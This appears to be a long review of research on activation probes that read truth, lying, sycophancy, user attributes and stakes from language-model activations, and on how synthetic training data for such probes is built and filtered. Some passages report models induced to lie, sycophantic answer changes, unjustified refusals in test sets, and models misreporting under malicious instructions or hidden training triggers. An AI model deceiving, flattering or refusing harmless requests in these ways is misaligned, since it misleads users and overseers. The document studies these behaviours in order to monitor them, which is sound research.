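Azaria and Mitchell trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that the probe could not succeed by learning facts about one topic. Their probes were small neural networks, not linear probes, and averaged 71% accuracy on OPT-6.7B and 83% on LLaMA-2-7B. But nearly all the sentences, across all six topics, were affirmative.

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes for a larger model, LLaMA-30B, and tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these statements were true, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. The ranges below cover three layers.

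| Topic | Affirmative statements | Negations | Negations, after training on some negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative versions of the test statements to the training data, along with negations from the other topic. The probes still did little better than guessing. However, when they tested negated scientific facts, only 550 of the more than 16,000 training statements were negations, which may have been too few to change the probe much.

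The probes did worse than guessing on negated facts, but better than they would have done by ignoring the word "not". In that case they would have been wrong about a negation whenever they were right about the original, and their accuracy would have been about 18%. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model may represent both truth and "close association", such as the link between "Beijing" and "China". In sentences about cities, the two are positively correlated when the sentence is affirmative and negatively correlated when it is negated.

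A made-up model with two numbers in each activation shows how this can mislead a probe. The first number is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second is 1 if the city and country in the statement are closely associated and −1 if they are not. The probe computes a weighted sum of the two numbers and labels the statement "true" if the sum is positive.

| Statement | Activation | Sum with weights (1, 1) | Sum with weights (1, 0) |
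|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Paris is in Canada (false) | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Canada (true) | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

A difference-of-means probe trained on the first two statements has weights proportional to (1, 1). It classifies both correctly but gives both negated statements a sum of 0, so it can't tell them apart. If the model represented association twice as strongly as truth, the weights would be proportional to (1, 2) and the probe would misclassify both negated statements, which is how accuracy can fall below 50%. When the training data include all four statements, association cancels out of the class means, and the weights are proportional to (1, 0).

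Contrast-consistent search, which fits a probe to pairs of opposite statements without labels, also failed Levinstein and Herrmann's test. The probe reached a very low loss, but its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, it gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so it had mostly learned which sentences contained a negation. Subtracting the average activation of each group, as Burns and colleagues recommend, did not prevent this.

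Later researchers added negated statements to the training data. *Truth is Universal* describes a classifier that was designed to overcome the problem and distinguishes simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. According to Ying and colleagues, the paper also explained the earlier failures by showing that truth occupies two dimensions of the activations rather than one.

### Templates with one topic each

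Marks and Tegmark built a collection of small datasets, each with a single topic and a fixed template, so that the statements in a dataset differ in little besides their truth. The topic and grammar change from one dataset to another, so researchers can train a probe on one dataset and test whether its direction also separates true from false statements in the others.

| Dataset | Example | Label | Statements |
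|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Baghdad is in China. | False | Two per city |
| Negated cities | The city of Paris is not in France. | False | Two per city |
| Translations | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". | False | 354 |
| Negated translations | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". | True | 354 |
| Larger than | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | False | 1,980 |
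| Smaller than | Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four. | True | 1,980 |
| Conjunctions | It is the case both that the city of Paris is in France and that the city of Chicago is in Canada. | False | 1,500 |
| Disjunctions | The same two statements, joined by "either … or" | True | 1,500 |

The dataset includes cities from a public list that have more than 500,000 people and are in widely recognized countries. It excludes city-states and any city that shares its name with another on the list. Each city appears once with its own country and once with a wrong one.

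Marks and Tegmark chose the wrong countries for false statements in proportion to how often each country appears in the true ones. China has many large cities, so if every country had been equally likely to appear in a false statement, most statements ending in "China" would have been true. A probe could then have done well by recognizing the word.

The number comparisons use the 45 numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine that are not multiples of ten. Pairing each number with every other gives 45 × 44 = 1,980 statements. Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the translation list by hand and deleted words with more than one good translation.

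A conjunction is true only if both of its parts are. If the parts were independent and each true half the time, only a quarter of the conjunctions would be true. Marks and Tegmark kept the parts independent but made each one true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, for conjunctions and about 0.29 for disjunctions, so that about half of each kind of statement would be true. A probe that read only the second part of each conjunction would still be right about 79% of the time, since a false second part makes the whole false. A high score on conjunctions alone therefore does not prove that a probe reads the truth of the whole sentence.

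Marks and Tegmark also adapted three less carefully curated datasets from earlier work for testing: 1,200 statements about companies from Azaria and Mitchell, 4,450 claims written by GPT-3 and labeled by people, and 31,960 statements made to test factual recall. One of the GPT-3 claims labeled true is "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", which is true in botany but false in cooking.

### Separating truth from probability

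A language model's main task is to predict text, so its activations contain information about which words it expects. True sentences are often more probable than false ones, so a probe meant to detect truth might be detecting only probability. Marks and Tegmark calculated the correlation between statements' truth labels and the log probabilities that LLaMA-2-70B gave them. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together perfectly, 0 means that they have no linear relation, and −1 means that one falls as the other rises.

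| | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 | −0.63 |
| Translations | 0.95 | −0.89 |

Truth and probability are hard to separate in affirmative statements. Negation reverses the relation between them. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B still assigns France the highest probability of any country, though that completion is false. A probe that detects only probability should therefore do well on the affirmative datasets and badly on the negated ones.

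Marks and Tegmark also made a dataset, called "likely", for training a probe on probability instead of truth. It contains 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens that LLaMA-13B generated without a prompt. The final token of each passage is either the one the model gave the highest probability or the one it ranked 100th. The passages are not factual claims, so a probe trained on them can learn whether text is probable but not whether it is true. Such probes worked well on translations but did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones. The better truth probes must therefore be detecting something besides probability.

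A sentence's probability is a poor measure of its truth even without negation, because it also depends on the sentence's length and how common its words are. Azaria and Mitchell found that OPT-6.7B gave "Humans don't need water" about 400,000 times the probability of "H2O is water, which is essential for humans".

### Five kinds of truth

Statements about cities, translations and number comparisons are all plain matters of fact. Ying and colleagues built a dataset called FLEED to find out whether a model represents other kinds of truth in the same way. The name stands for the fictional, logical, empirical, ethical and definitional statements it contains.

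| Kind | True claim | False version |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional | Captain America's real name is Steve Rogers. | Captain America's real name is Tony Stark. |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
| Definitional | A triangle is a polygon with three sides and three angles. | The same sentence, with "four" in place of "three" both times |

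Ying and colleagues used a language model, Gemini-3-Pro, to write the claims in these four groups. For the empirical group, they requested 300 basic, widely known and easily verifiable facts from a range of subjects. They used a second prompt to have the model make each claim false by adding "not" or "no", replacing a key term with its opposite, changing a quantity or substituting wrong information. They then removed poor or ambiguous examples by hand, which left about 600 true and 600 false claims in each group, or 4,800 in all.

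For the ethical examples, Ying and colleagues selected 4,000 short descriptions of actions from an existing dataset, ETHICS. Each is followed by a chatbot reply of "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". The labels record what people generally judge to be right, since these replies can't be checked against a reference work. The fictional examples include statements such as "Peter Pan can fly", which counts as true although Peter Pan does not exist. A probe that works on both fictional and empirical statements can't be detecting only whether a sentence describes the real world.

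The variety of false versions makes it harder for a probe to succeed by relying on one telltale feature. But the second prompt only turned true claims into false ones, so "not" should be more common in the false claims. In Marks and Tegmark's negated datasets, by contrast, half the sentences with "not" are true. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that model-written claims may contain subtle biases and misleading cues like this.

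### Labels from instructions and earlier answers

An instruction to lie gives a useful label only if the model follows it. *Localizing Lying in Llama* counted LLaMA-2-70b-chat as dishonest only if its accuracy on true-or-false questions fell significantly below chance. The researchers found it surprisingly difficult to make the model lie and had to word the prompts carefully. Without this check, many examples labeled as lies could have been honest answers.

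To separate honesty from factual truth, Ying and colleagues combined Azaria and Mitchell's statements with the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". They labeled true statements as lies and false ones as honest, because a user who gives this instruction expects falsehoods. These labels reverse the factual ones, so a probe that detects factual truth should fail on them. Calling the true statements lies is debatable, because a person who played the part badly by telling the truth would not usually be accused of lying.

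Their sycophancy dataset takes its labels from the model's earlier answers. They built it in several steps:

1. They asked the model multiple-choice questions about science, technology and mathematics, with no other context, and recorded its answers.
2. They asked again, this time after a short biography of the user. In one, a Stanford physics professor says that she has considered the question carefully and names the answer she believes is right.
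3. They selected cases where the model dropped its original answer and adopted the user's, and labeled these as sycophantic lies.
4. They paired each with a case that had the same question and biography, but in which the user had named the model's original answer and the model kept it.

The model wrote both answers in each pair, and both agree with the user, so a probe can't succeed by detecting agreement. Only one of them contradicts the answer the model gave without pressure.

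Llama-3.3-70B changed its answer to match the user's in only 8.5% of cases, more often when it was less confident or its first answer was wrong. This raises a doubt about the labels, because a physics professor's opinion is evidence, and an unsure model may have changed its mind. Levinstein and Herrmann describe a similar dispute in economics, where critics of experiments on how wording affects choices argue that the subjects may have learned something from the wording. Ying and colleagues tried keeping only cases where the model gave its first answer a probability above 0.5, and separately only those where its first answer was correct. The probe results were almost the same. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because even a correct and fairly confident person may defer to an expert.

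### Facts stated in a passage

Researchers can invent facts and state them in a passage, for example that Carol lives in Italy, so that they don't have to establish which facts the model learned in training. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) uses such passages for propositional probes. These produce statements such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy) from the model's activations, whereas truth probes score a given statement as true or false.

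For each passage, Feng and colleagues drew two names, two countries, two occupations and two foods from fixed lists, without repeats, to make six facts about two people. A template turned these facts into sentences such as "Carol lives in Italy" and "Samuel works as cleaner". GPT-3.5-turbo then rewrote each passage as a short story and translated the story into Spanish. The researchers trained the probes only on the template version, using activations from layer 20 of Tulu-2-13B's 40 layers, and tested them on the stories and their translations.

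The first step is to detect which values a passage mentions. For each country, Feng and colleagues averaged the activations for that country and subtracted the average over all countries:

direction for Italy = mean activation for Italy − average of the means for all countries

This method extends the difference of means to more than two classes. The probe multiplies an activation by each country's direction and predicts the country with the highest result. If no result is above a threshold, it classifies the token as representing no country.

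These probes alone can't tell "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru" from "Alice lives in Peru. Bob lives in Laos", because both contain the same names and countries. The second step is therefore to match them. Earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt had found that an activation is roughly a sum of two parts, one for the word and one that links it to other words:

activation at "Alice" = part for "Alice" + link 1
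activation at "Laos" = part for "Laos" + link 1′

Link 1 and link 1′ are different lists of numbers, but the model treats them as matching. To find out which links match, Feng and colleagues first shifted the activations so that the links for the two people became indistinguishable. The model then did no better than chance at choosing between the two countries when asked where Alice lived. They then calculated which pairs of small changes, one to the activations for the names and one to those for the countries, would make the correct answer more likely again. From these they derived a score for how strongly any two activations are linked, and the probe assigns each country, food and occupation to the name with the highest score.

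On the stories and the Spanish versions, the probes did nearly as well as asking the model directly. When a malicious instruction, a hidden trigger from training or a gender stereotype led the model to misreport a passage, the probes' output was closer than the model's answers to what the passage stated. However, the probes can output only values on their lists, so they could not identify a country that was not listed. The stories' labels could also be wrong, because GPT-3.5-turbo may have dropped or changed facts when it rewrote the passages.

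## Conversations written by language models

A researcher can check in an atlas whether Paris is in France, but no reference work lists the ages of chatbot users, and chat logs rarely include them. Chen and colleagues found no suitable collection of labeled conversations between people and chatbots for their user-attribute probes, so they had language models write one.

Some labeled conversations with real people do exist. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used two collections in which participants reported their age, gender, education and other attributes. PRISM has 8,011 conversations with 1,500 people in 75 countries, and the Community Alignment Dataset has 26,521 English conversations with 1,220 people in India and the United States.

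A real conversation often contains little evidence of who is typing. In three-quarters of the Community Alignment conversations, the participants started from an assigned message, such as a request for cafes in Pondicherry. When Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a strong reasoning model, to guess seven attributes from PRISM conversations, it did better than always naming the most common group for only two, gender and English proficiency. Probes trained on Community Alignment and PRISM also scored low. Generated conversations contain much stronger evidence, but their labels record only what the generator was told to write.

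### From a label to a conversation

To make a conversation labeled "adolescent", Chen and colleagues asked a generator for a conversation between an AI assistant and a human user aged 13 to 17. They specified that the topic or the user's way of talking should reflect the user's age. The generator wrote both sides, so the user is fictional.

GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote the conversations. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-Chat was also the model later probed, so it wrote part of its own probes' training data. The dataset has 13,900 unique conversations, with an average of 7.5 turns. Each conversation has a label for only one attribute.

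| Attribute | Groups | Conversations | Average per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Child (under 13), adolescent (13–17), adult (18–64), older adult (over 64) | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Gender | Male, female | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| Education | Some schooling, high school, college and beyond | 4,500 | 1,500 |
| Socioeconomic status | Lower, middle, upper | 3,000 | 1,000 |

For each attribute, they used two or three versions of the prompt, which differ mainly in how openly the user may reveal the attribute.

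| Attribute | Share of conversations | Instruction about the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 50% | The user may or may not state their age |
| Age | 50% | The same, but a stated age must be a number and not a range |
| Gender | 72% | The conversation should reflect the user's gender |
| Gender | 28% | The same, with the hint that it may show in how users refer to themselves or their partner |
| Education | 66% | The conversation should reflect the user's education directly or indirectly |
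| Education | 34%, in two versions | The same or more direct, and the user may mention a diploma or degree |
| Socioeconomic status | 50% | The user may or may not state their status |
| Socioeconomic status | 50% | The conversation should show that the user belongs to one class and not to the other two |

The rule about numbers was presumably added because characters said they were "between 13 and 17", which a real teenager wouldn't say. The age ranges in the prompts also differ slightly from the official groups. In the prompts, a child is below 12 and an older adult is above 65, so no prompt covers a user who is exactly 12 or 65.

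These prompts make the attribute much more visible than it usually is. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg reveals almost nothing about their gender, but a model told to make the conversation reflect gender has to add a clue, and a stereotype is the easiest one to add. The dataset therefore probably has few ordinary conversations that reveal nothing, and few users who are unusual for their group, such as a retired woman asking about a new video game. The text alone may also be enough to predict the label, so *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares the probes with predictions made only from the text.

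Chen and colleagues may have made the problem worse for Llama-2-Chat by telling it in its standing instructions to keep its responses "socially unbiased" while also asking it for conversations that reflect the user's gender or class. They didn't give GPT-3.5 that instruction, so the two generators may have differed in how strongly they relied on stereotypes.

They also generated conversations for non-binary users at first, but dropped this group because the conversations and the resulting probes did not distinguish gender identity from sexual orientation. They argue that their system can still represent a user as neither male nor female, because it has a separate probe for each. This is doubtful because, with only two groups, both probes train on the same conversations with the labels swapped, so the weights of one should be close to the negatives of the other's. A conversation that scores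 0.9 for "male" would then score about 0.1 for "female", and the two scores could never both be low.

Language models differ in how they write the user's side of a conversation. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) trained language models to imitate the users in different datasets. When two of these simulated users had the same goals and talked to the same chatbot, a classifier could still tell their conversations apart. Even a classifier trained only on the original human conversations did much better than chance. Ready-made generators such as GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat probably differ in similar ways. If one of them wrote most of the "child" conversations and the other most of the "adult" ones, a probe could succeed by recognizing the generator. A dataset that mixes generators should therefore have each one write the same share of the conversations for every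 label.

### Varying everything except the label

A generator that is simply asked for examples of a concept tends to take shortcuts. When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for messages about high-stakes and low-stakes situations, it relied too heavily on a few specific words. They therefore had it invent the situations first and write the messages afterwards:

1. GPT-4o wrote two situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, in the same domain and with the same kind of people. The prompt also named a factor that should determine the stakes, such as permanent harm.
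2. GPT-4o wrote one message for each situation. Both messages had to be in the same language, tone and style and of about the same length, and as similar as the situations allowed.
3. The researchers removed messages whose stakes were ambiguous or whose wording gave the label away.

In one example, the domain was the environment, the people were teachers and students, and the factor was permanent harm. In the high-stakes situation, a class cleaning a beach finds dead fish and discovers that a chemical plant is illegally discharging waste. In the low-stakes situation, students lose interest in a school composting project. GPT-4o then wrote a question for each situation, in English and in a vulnerable tone. In the first, the writer asks how a small town can gather evidence before the damage becomes irreversible. In the second, the writer asks how an anxious teacher can revive the students'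 enthusiasm.

McKenzie and colleagues repeated this with 17 factors, 14 kinds of people and more than 40 topics. The finished dataset has 8,000 messages, which took about three hours to generate. It varies each feature that might otherwise be confused with the stakes.

| Feature | Versions and number of messages |
|---|---|
| Language | English (4,862), Hindi (1,078), German (1,052), French (1,008) |
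| Length | About 20 words (2,940), 50 words (2,359), 100 words (1,664), 200 words (1,037) |
| Tone | Casual (2,295), overly polite (2,033), vulnerable (1,851), angry (1,821) |
| Style | Third person (1,924), character's perspective (1,680), question (1,518), response to the situation (1,501), prompt to a language model (1,377) |

Suppose that, without this design, 80% of angry messages were high-stakes and 80% of calm ones were low-stakes. A probe that detected only anger would then be 80% accurate. When both messages in every pair have the same tone, exactly half of the angry messages are high-stakes, so anger doesn't help predict the label. Tones and languages need not be equally common, as long as each has the same share of high-stakes messages. English messages, for example, are more than four times as common as those in any other language.

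This protects only against features that someone thought to control, and only if the generator follows the instructions. In the example, both messages were supposed to sound vulnerable, but the high-stakes one opens with a desperate plea for help and the other with a mild complaint about waning interest. Their subjects also differ, since one is about pollution and the other about compost. If the final step removes only one message from a pair, the balance is no longer exact. Still, McKenzie and colleagues found that probes trained on a single language, length, tone or style worked about equally well on the others, so the probes don't seem to have learned any of these features instead of the stakes.

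### Pairs that share the user's message

If the label describes the chatbot's reply, the researcher can make pairs of conversations that share the same user message and differ only in the reply. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, built test sets of these pairs for two concepts: whether a reply could harm someone and whether it follows the user's instruction. The second concept has six sets, each for a different way of failing to follow an instruction.

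| Kind of failure | Reply that follows the instruction | Reply that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified refusal | Answers a harmless question | Declines to answer it |
| Biased substitution | Gives the objective answer that the user requested | Gives the stereotyped answer that the user said they preferred |
| Embellishment | Answers from the original text | Answers from a more moralizing rewrite of it |
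| Contradiction | Treats a health document as the user asked | Gives the opposite answer |
| Outdated document | Uses the document the user has just supplied | Repeats the answer based on an earlier document |
| Outdated question | Answers the latest question | Rephrases the answer to the previous one |

A probe that depends only on the user's message gives both conversations in a pair the same score. It must be right about one and wrong about the other, so its accuracy is exactly 50%. The activations over the user's message cannot depend on the reply that follows, so they are identical in both conversations, and any difference a probe detects must come from the reply.

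The reply can still give a probe a shortcut. The refusals in the first set use templated wording, so a probe could separate these pairs by learning to recognize a refusal. Probes seem to do this, because those trained only on these refusals did little better than chance on the other five kinds of failure.

Exact pairs like these are not possible for user attributes, because the evidence is in the user's own messages. The looser pairs of McKenzie and colleagues are a better example to follow. For example, a generator could write the same request for holiday ideas twice, as a 15-year-old and as a 70-year-old, with the same length and tone. Chen and colleagues instead suggested that the topic might reflect the user's age, so a probe trained on their data could learn to associate homework with "adolescent" and pensions with "older adult".

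### How many examples a probe needs

Chen and colleagues generated at least 1,000 conversations per group, but the accuracy of their probes roughly leveled off at 300 to 500. They measured accuracy on held-out conversations from the same prompts, so the result indicates how much data a probe needs for conversations from those prompts, but not for other kinds.

Checkervarty studied this second question for high-stakes situations, harmful replies and instruction following. Fourteen test sets cover the three concepts, with 6,462 conversations in total. Four language models (Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra) wrote the training data, 600 conversations for each concept and prompt. The main probes read layer 32 of Gemma-3-27B and use softmax-weighted pooling. Checkervarty trained them on 10 to 590 conversations, usually with eight random samples of each size.

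The generator received two kinds of prompt. A general prompt defined the concept, gave one example and listed 25 openings that the generator had already used and should avoid. A detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets and specified one kind to write at a time.

A learning curve shows how AUROC rises with the number of training conversations, n. Checkervarty fitted each curve with the formula

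AUROC = L + (U − L)/(1 + (n/m)^(−k))

L is where the curve starts, U is the level it approaches, and k is how steeply it rises. The number m is the half-gain size. When n = m, the fraction is (U − L)/2, so the probe has made half of its eventual improvement. Here are two made-up curves that both rise from 0.5 towards 0.9, with k = 1.

| Training conversations | AUROC if m = 22 | AUROC if m = 164 |
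|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| 22 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 80 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 164 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 590 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

A probe with a half-gain size m of 164 needs 590 conversations to reach what a probe with an m of 22 reaches with 80. Checkervarty found a median m of 22 for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, and 164 for instruction following. The actual results with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the generator and the detailed prompt show the same gap.

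| Training conversations | High-stakes situations | Harmful replies | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 80 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| 590 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

Probes can detect instruction following. When Checkervarty trained the same type of probe on examples from the test distributions, the average AUROC was about 0.98 for all three concepts. The order of the concepts was similar in three smaller models, although probes on the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, barely learned to detect instruction following.

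The exact half-gain sizes are less certain than their order. A third of the curves with a clear rise have a 95% interval for m that spans more than a factor of ten. Flat curves have no half-gain size, so the medians exclude them. Most of the flat curves came from instruction-following probes that never rose above chance, so the median of 164 for this concept understates how hard it can be.

The concept and the test set together explain 42–45% of the variation in half-gain size (on a logarithmic scale). The generator, the probed model and the prompt explain less than 10%, and the rest is noise or depends on particular combinations of these factors. The choice of generator matters most for instruction following, the concept that needs the most data, where it explains as much of the variation as the test set does (20–25% each).

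### The coverage test

Instruction following has six test sets and the other concepts have four each, so it might need more data simply because there are more kinds of conversation to learn. Checkervarty tested this by labeling every training conversation with the kind it belongs to. For each test set, three groups of probes then trained on different parts of the data:

- only conversations of the same kind as the test set
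- the whole mixture
- the mixture without that kind

If different kinds of conversation can substitute for each other, a probe needs about as many conversations from the mixture as from the matching kind. If they cannot, only the matching conversations help, so with six equally common kinds the probe needs about six times as many from the mixture. Checkervarty also trained probes on one kind and tested them on the others. The table gives medians for generated conversations, with medians for conversations from existing datasets in parentheses.

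| | High-stakes situations | Harmful replies | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, matching kind only | 7 (12) | 7 (9) | 11 (17) |
| Half-gain size, whole mixture | 8 (16) | 18 (20) | 117 (75) |
| Mixture size divided by matching size | 1.2 (1.5) | 2.1 (2.5) | 5.3 (4.7) |
| Share of the improvement that remains without the matching kind | 95% (95%) | 90% (76%) | 67% (51%) |
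| AUROC when trained on one kind and tested on the others | 0.98 (0.87) | 0.86 (0.75) | 0.80 (0.59) |

A single kind of conversation is almost equally easy to learn for all three concepts. Instruction following needs about ten times as many generated conversations as the other two concepts when training uses the whole mixture, but only about 1.6 times as many when it uses the matching kind alone. On a logarithmic scale, poor coverage accounts for 79% of the gap between instruction following and the other concepts with generated conversations, and 66% with existing ones.

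The number of kinds cannot explain this by itself. High-stakes situations come in four quite different kinds: chatbot conversations, medical records, doctor-patient conversations, and requests to software tools. If the number of kinds were the whole explanation, the mixture would have to be about four times as large as the matching kind, but it is only 1.2 times as large.

A likely reason is that stakes always depend on how bad the consequences could be, while failures to follow an instruction have less in common. A refusal and an answer based on an outdated document, for example, look very different and are failures only in relation to what the user asked. Checkervarty cites Heo and colleagues, who found a direction for instruction following that did not carry over between types of instruction.

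The angles between directions are not enough to determine which kinds of data can substitute for each other. Checkervarty computed a difference-of-means direction for each kind, and the directions for the same concept were about equally unrelated for all three concepts. But the direction for one kind of high-stakes situation classified other kinds with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for instruction following. Two directions can be nearly perpendicular and still rank examples similarly, so researchers have to train a probe on one kind of data and test it on another to find out whether the first covers the second.

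### When variety matters more than volume

For a concept like instruction following, leaving out some kinds of conversation is a bigger problem than having few examples of each. Twenty conversations of each of the six kinds would exceed the typical half-gain size of 11 for every kind. Training a probe on 120 conversations that are all refusals would improve it little on the other five kinds.

Adding more generated conversations can make a probe worse. With the general prompt and Llama-3.3-70B as the generator, the AUROC for instruction following reached 0.78 at 80 conversations and then fell to 0.71 at 590. The detailed prompt, which listed the missing kinds of conversation, raised the final AUROC to 0.88. It added between 0.14 and 0.18 for three of the four generators and 0.03 for the fourth. The gain was much smaller for harmful replies, where the general prompt had already done well.

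Checkervarty cites a similar finding for truth probes. Liu and colleagues found that 10 examples from each dataset worked as well as 800, while adding more datasets kept improving the probe. The early truth datasets also had too little variety, with thousands of statements but almost no negations.

For high-stakes situations, any one kind of conversation can be left out of the training data with little loss in performance, but a single kind is not enough. Probes trained on one generated kind had a median AUROC of only 0.80 on the test sets for the other kinds, compared with about 0.93 for probes trained on the whole mixture. Checkervarty calls variety nearly redundant because one kind covers the rest, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. Mixing generators also helped with this concept. The average AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.93 as Checkervarty combined more of the 600-conversation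 sets, at a size where more conversations from a single generator would have added little. For instruction following, combining generators made almost no difference.

A developer can estimate the need for data before seeing any real users. The first step is to list the K kinds of conversation that the concept covers and generate some of each. The next is to train probes on one kind, test them on the others and call the typical AUROC T. Checkervarty then estimates how many times larger the mixture must be than a single kind as

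1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

The estimate is 1 if probes transfer perfectly (T = 1) and K if they do no better than chance (T = 0.5). For the six kinds of instruction following, T is 0.80 on generated conversations, so the estimate is 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.20 = 3, but the median measured value across the test sets was about 6. With existing conversations, T was 0.59, so the estimate is 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. Generated conversations of different kinds seem to resemble each other more than real ones do, so a developer who has only generated data should treat the estimate as a minimum. The estimate was within a factor of two of the measured value on 12 of 14 test sets with existing conversations, but on only 8 of 13 with generated ones.

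Generating more conversations, or more varied ones, doesn't help if the generator portrays that kind of conversation badly. Probes trained on existing conversations of the matching kind reached an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00, while those trained on generated conversations of the same kind leveled off between 0.84 and 0.96. Better prompts can close part of this gap. In another experiment, Claude Opus 5 read one test set and wrote five prompts for it. The resulting probes differed by up to 0.23 AUROC, although each was trained on the same number of conversations.

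Adding a few real examples to the synthetic training data also improves probes considerably. In a summary of their work on high-stakes situations, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that adding 32 labeled examples from the target datasets raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that adding 256 raised it above 0.97. The synthetic messages were still useful, because probes trained on both kinds of data did better than those trained on the 256 examples alone.

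Another approach is to generate examples that the current probe gets wrong. Checkervarty had language models write conversations intended to fool a probe, used another model to judge the correct labels, and retrained the probe on its mistakes. Ten rounds with the detailed description raised AUROC by 0.12 for instruction following but by less than 0.01 for harmful replies, and never beat the best ordinary prompt. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) generated training data with steered models. Steering produced better data than prompting for three of four concepts, but only in 41 of 136 settings, partly because stronger steering made the responses less varied.

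The coverage test would also suit user attributes, though none of these experiments involved them. An adolescent may state their age, mention a chemistry exam or write like a teenager. A researcher could sort the conversations by type of clue, train a probe on one type and test it on the others. If a probe trained on stated ages failed on conversations about school, a thousand conversations in which adolescents mostly state their age would cover much less than a thousand with varied clues.

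## Checking and filtering generated examples

A generator doesn't always follow its prompt. A researcher may request a conversation with a 15-year-old user and get one that a user of any age could have written, but that is still labeled "adolescent". To find such cases, an annotator, who may be a person or another model, reads each conversation without its label and guesses the user's attribute. Consistency is the share of conversations for which the guess matches the label.

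A consistent dataset can still lack diversity or contain hidden correlations. A thousand copies of "I'm 15 and I need help with my homework" would all be guessed correctly, but a probe trained on them would learn little about other adolescents. A hidden correlation occurs when a feature other than the attribute predicts the label, for example if the adolescents in a dataset all write in lower case and the adults never do.

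A generator and an annotator can also agree on a wrong label, so consistent labels aren't necessarily correct. A fictional user has no real age to check the label against, so one can only check whether people of the labeled age write such things, and whether people of other ages do too.

### GPT-4's guesses about the users

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 classify the users in their generated conversations. The last column of the table shows GPT-4's agreement with the labels, corrected for guessing as (agreement − guessing)/(1 − guessing). The correction assumes that the groups are equally large.

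| Attribute | Groups | Agreement with the label | Expected from guessing | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4 | 88% | 25% | 0.84 |
| Gender | 2 | 93% | 50% | 0.86 |
| Socioeconomic status | 3 | 95% | 33% | 0.93 |

Age has the lowest raw figure, but guessing one of four groups is harder than guessing one of two. After correcting for this, age and gender are almost equal. Chen and colleagues gave no figure for education, the attribute with the most conversations.

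They appear to have counted the disagreements without removing those conversations. They list 4,000 conversations for age and used all of them to train and test the age probes. If they had removed 12%, the total would probably not be such a round number. If the 88% agreement rate holds for the whole set, GPT-4 disagreed with the labels of about 480 conversations.

The best age probe matched the labels of 98% of held-out conversations, so it agreed with the generator's instructions more often than GPT-4 did. The probe had the advantage of training on thousands of examples, from which it could learn where this dataset separates, say, adolescents from young adults. It may also have learned patterns in the generators' writing that go with each label but that no reader would recognize as signs of age. We can't use a consistency figure to distinguish these explanations.

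Low consistency can also result from annotator errors. The forum post *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* describes tests of Llama-3.2-3B on 600 of the same age conversations. Some probes were about 95% accurate, but when the author asked the model itself to choose among the four age groups, it answered "child" for most users, whatever their label. With this model as the annotator, measured consistency would have been much lower than with GPT-4, and a filter based on its answers would have kept mostly conversations labeled "child".

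High consistency partly reflects how obvious the attribute is. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' test on real conversations, a strong model predicted only two of seven attributes better than always guessing the most common answer would. This suggests that Chen and colleagues' conversations reveal far more about their users than ordinary ones do.

### Filtering by score and confidence

McKenzie and colleagues removed doubtful examples. They asked GPT-4o, which had written the messages, to give each one a short reason, a stakes score and a confidence score, with both scores from 1 to 10. They dropped every message with a stakes score from 4 to 7 or a confidence score below 8. They labelled the remaining messages low-stakes if their stakes score was 1–3 and high-stakes if it was 8–10. The examples below show how these rules would apply to four made-up messages.

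| Situation the message was for | Score | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 9 | 9 | Kept as high-stakes |
| High-stakes | 6 | 9 | Removed |
| Low-stakes | 2 | 6 | Removed |
| High-stakes | 2 | 9 | Kept as low-stakes |

In the last row, a consistency filter would remove the message because the two labels disagree. This procedure keeps the message and replaces the generator's label with the annotator's.

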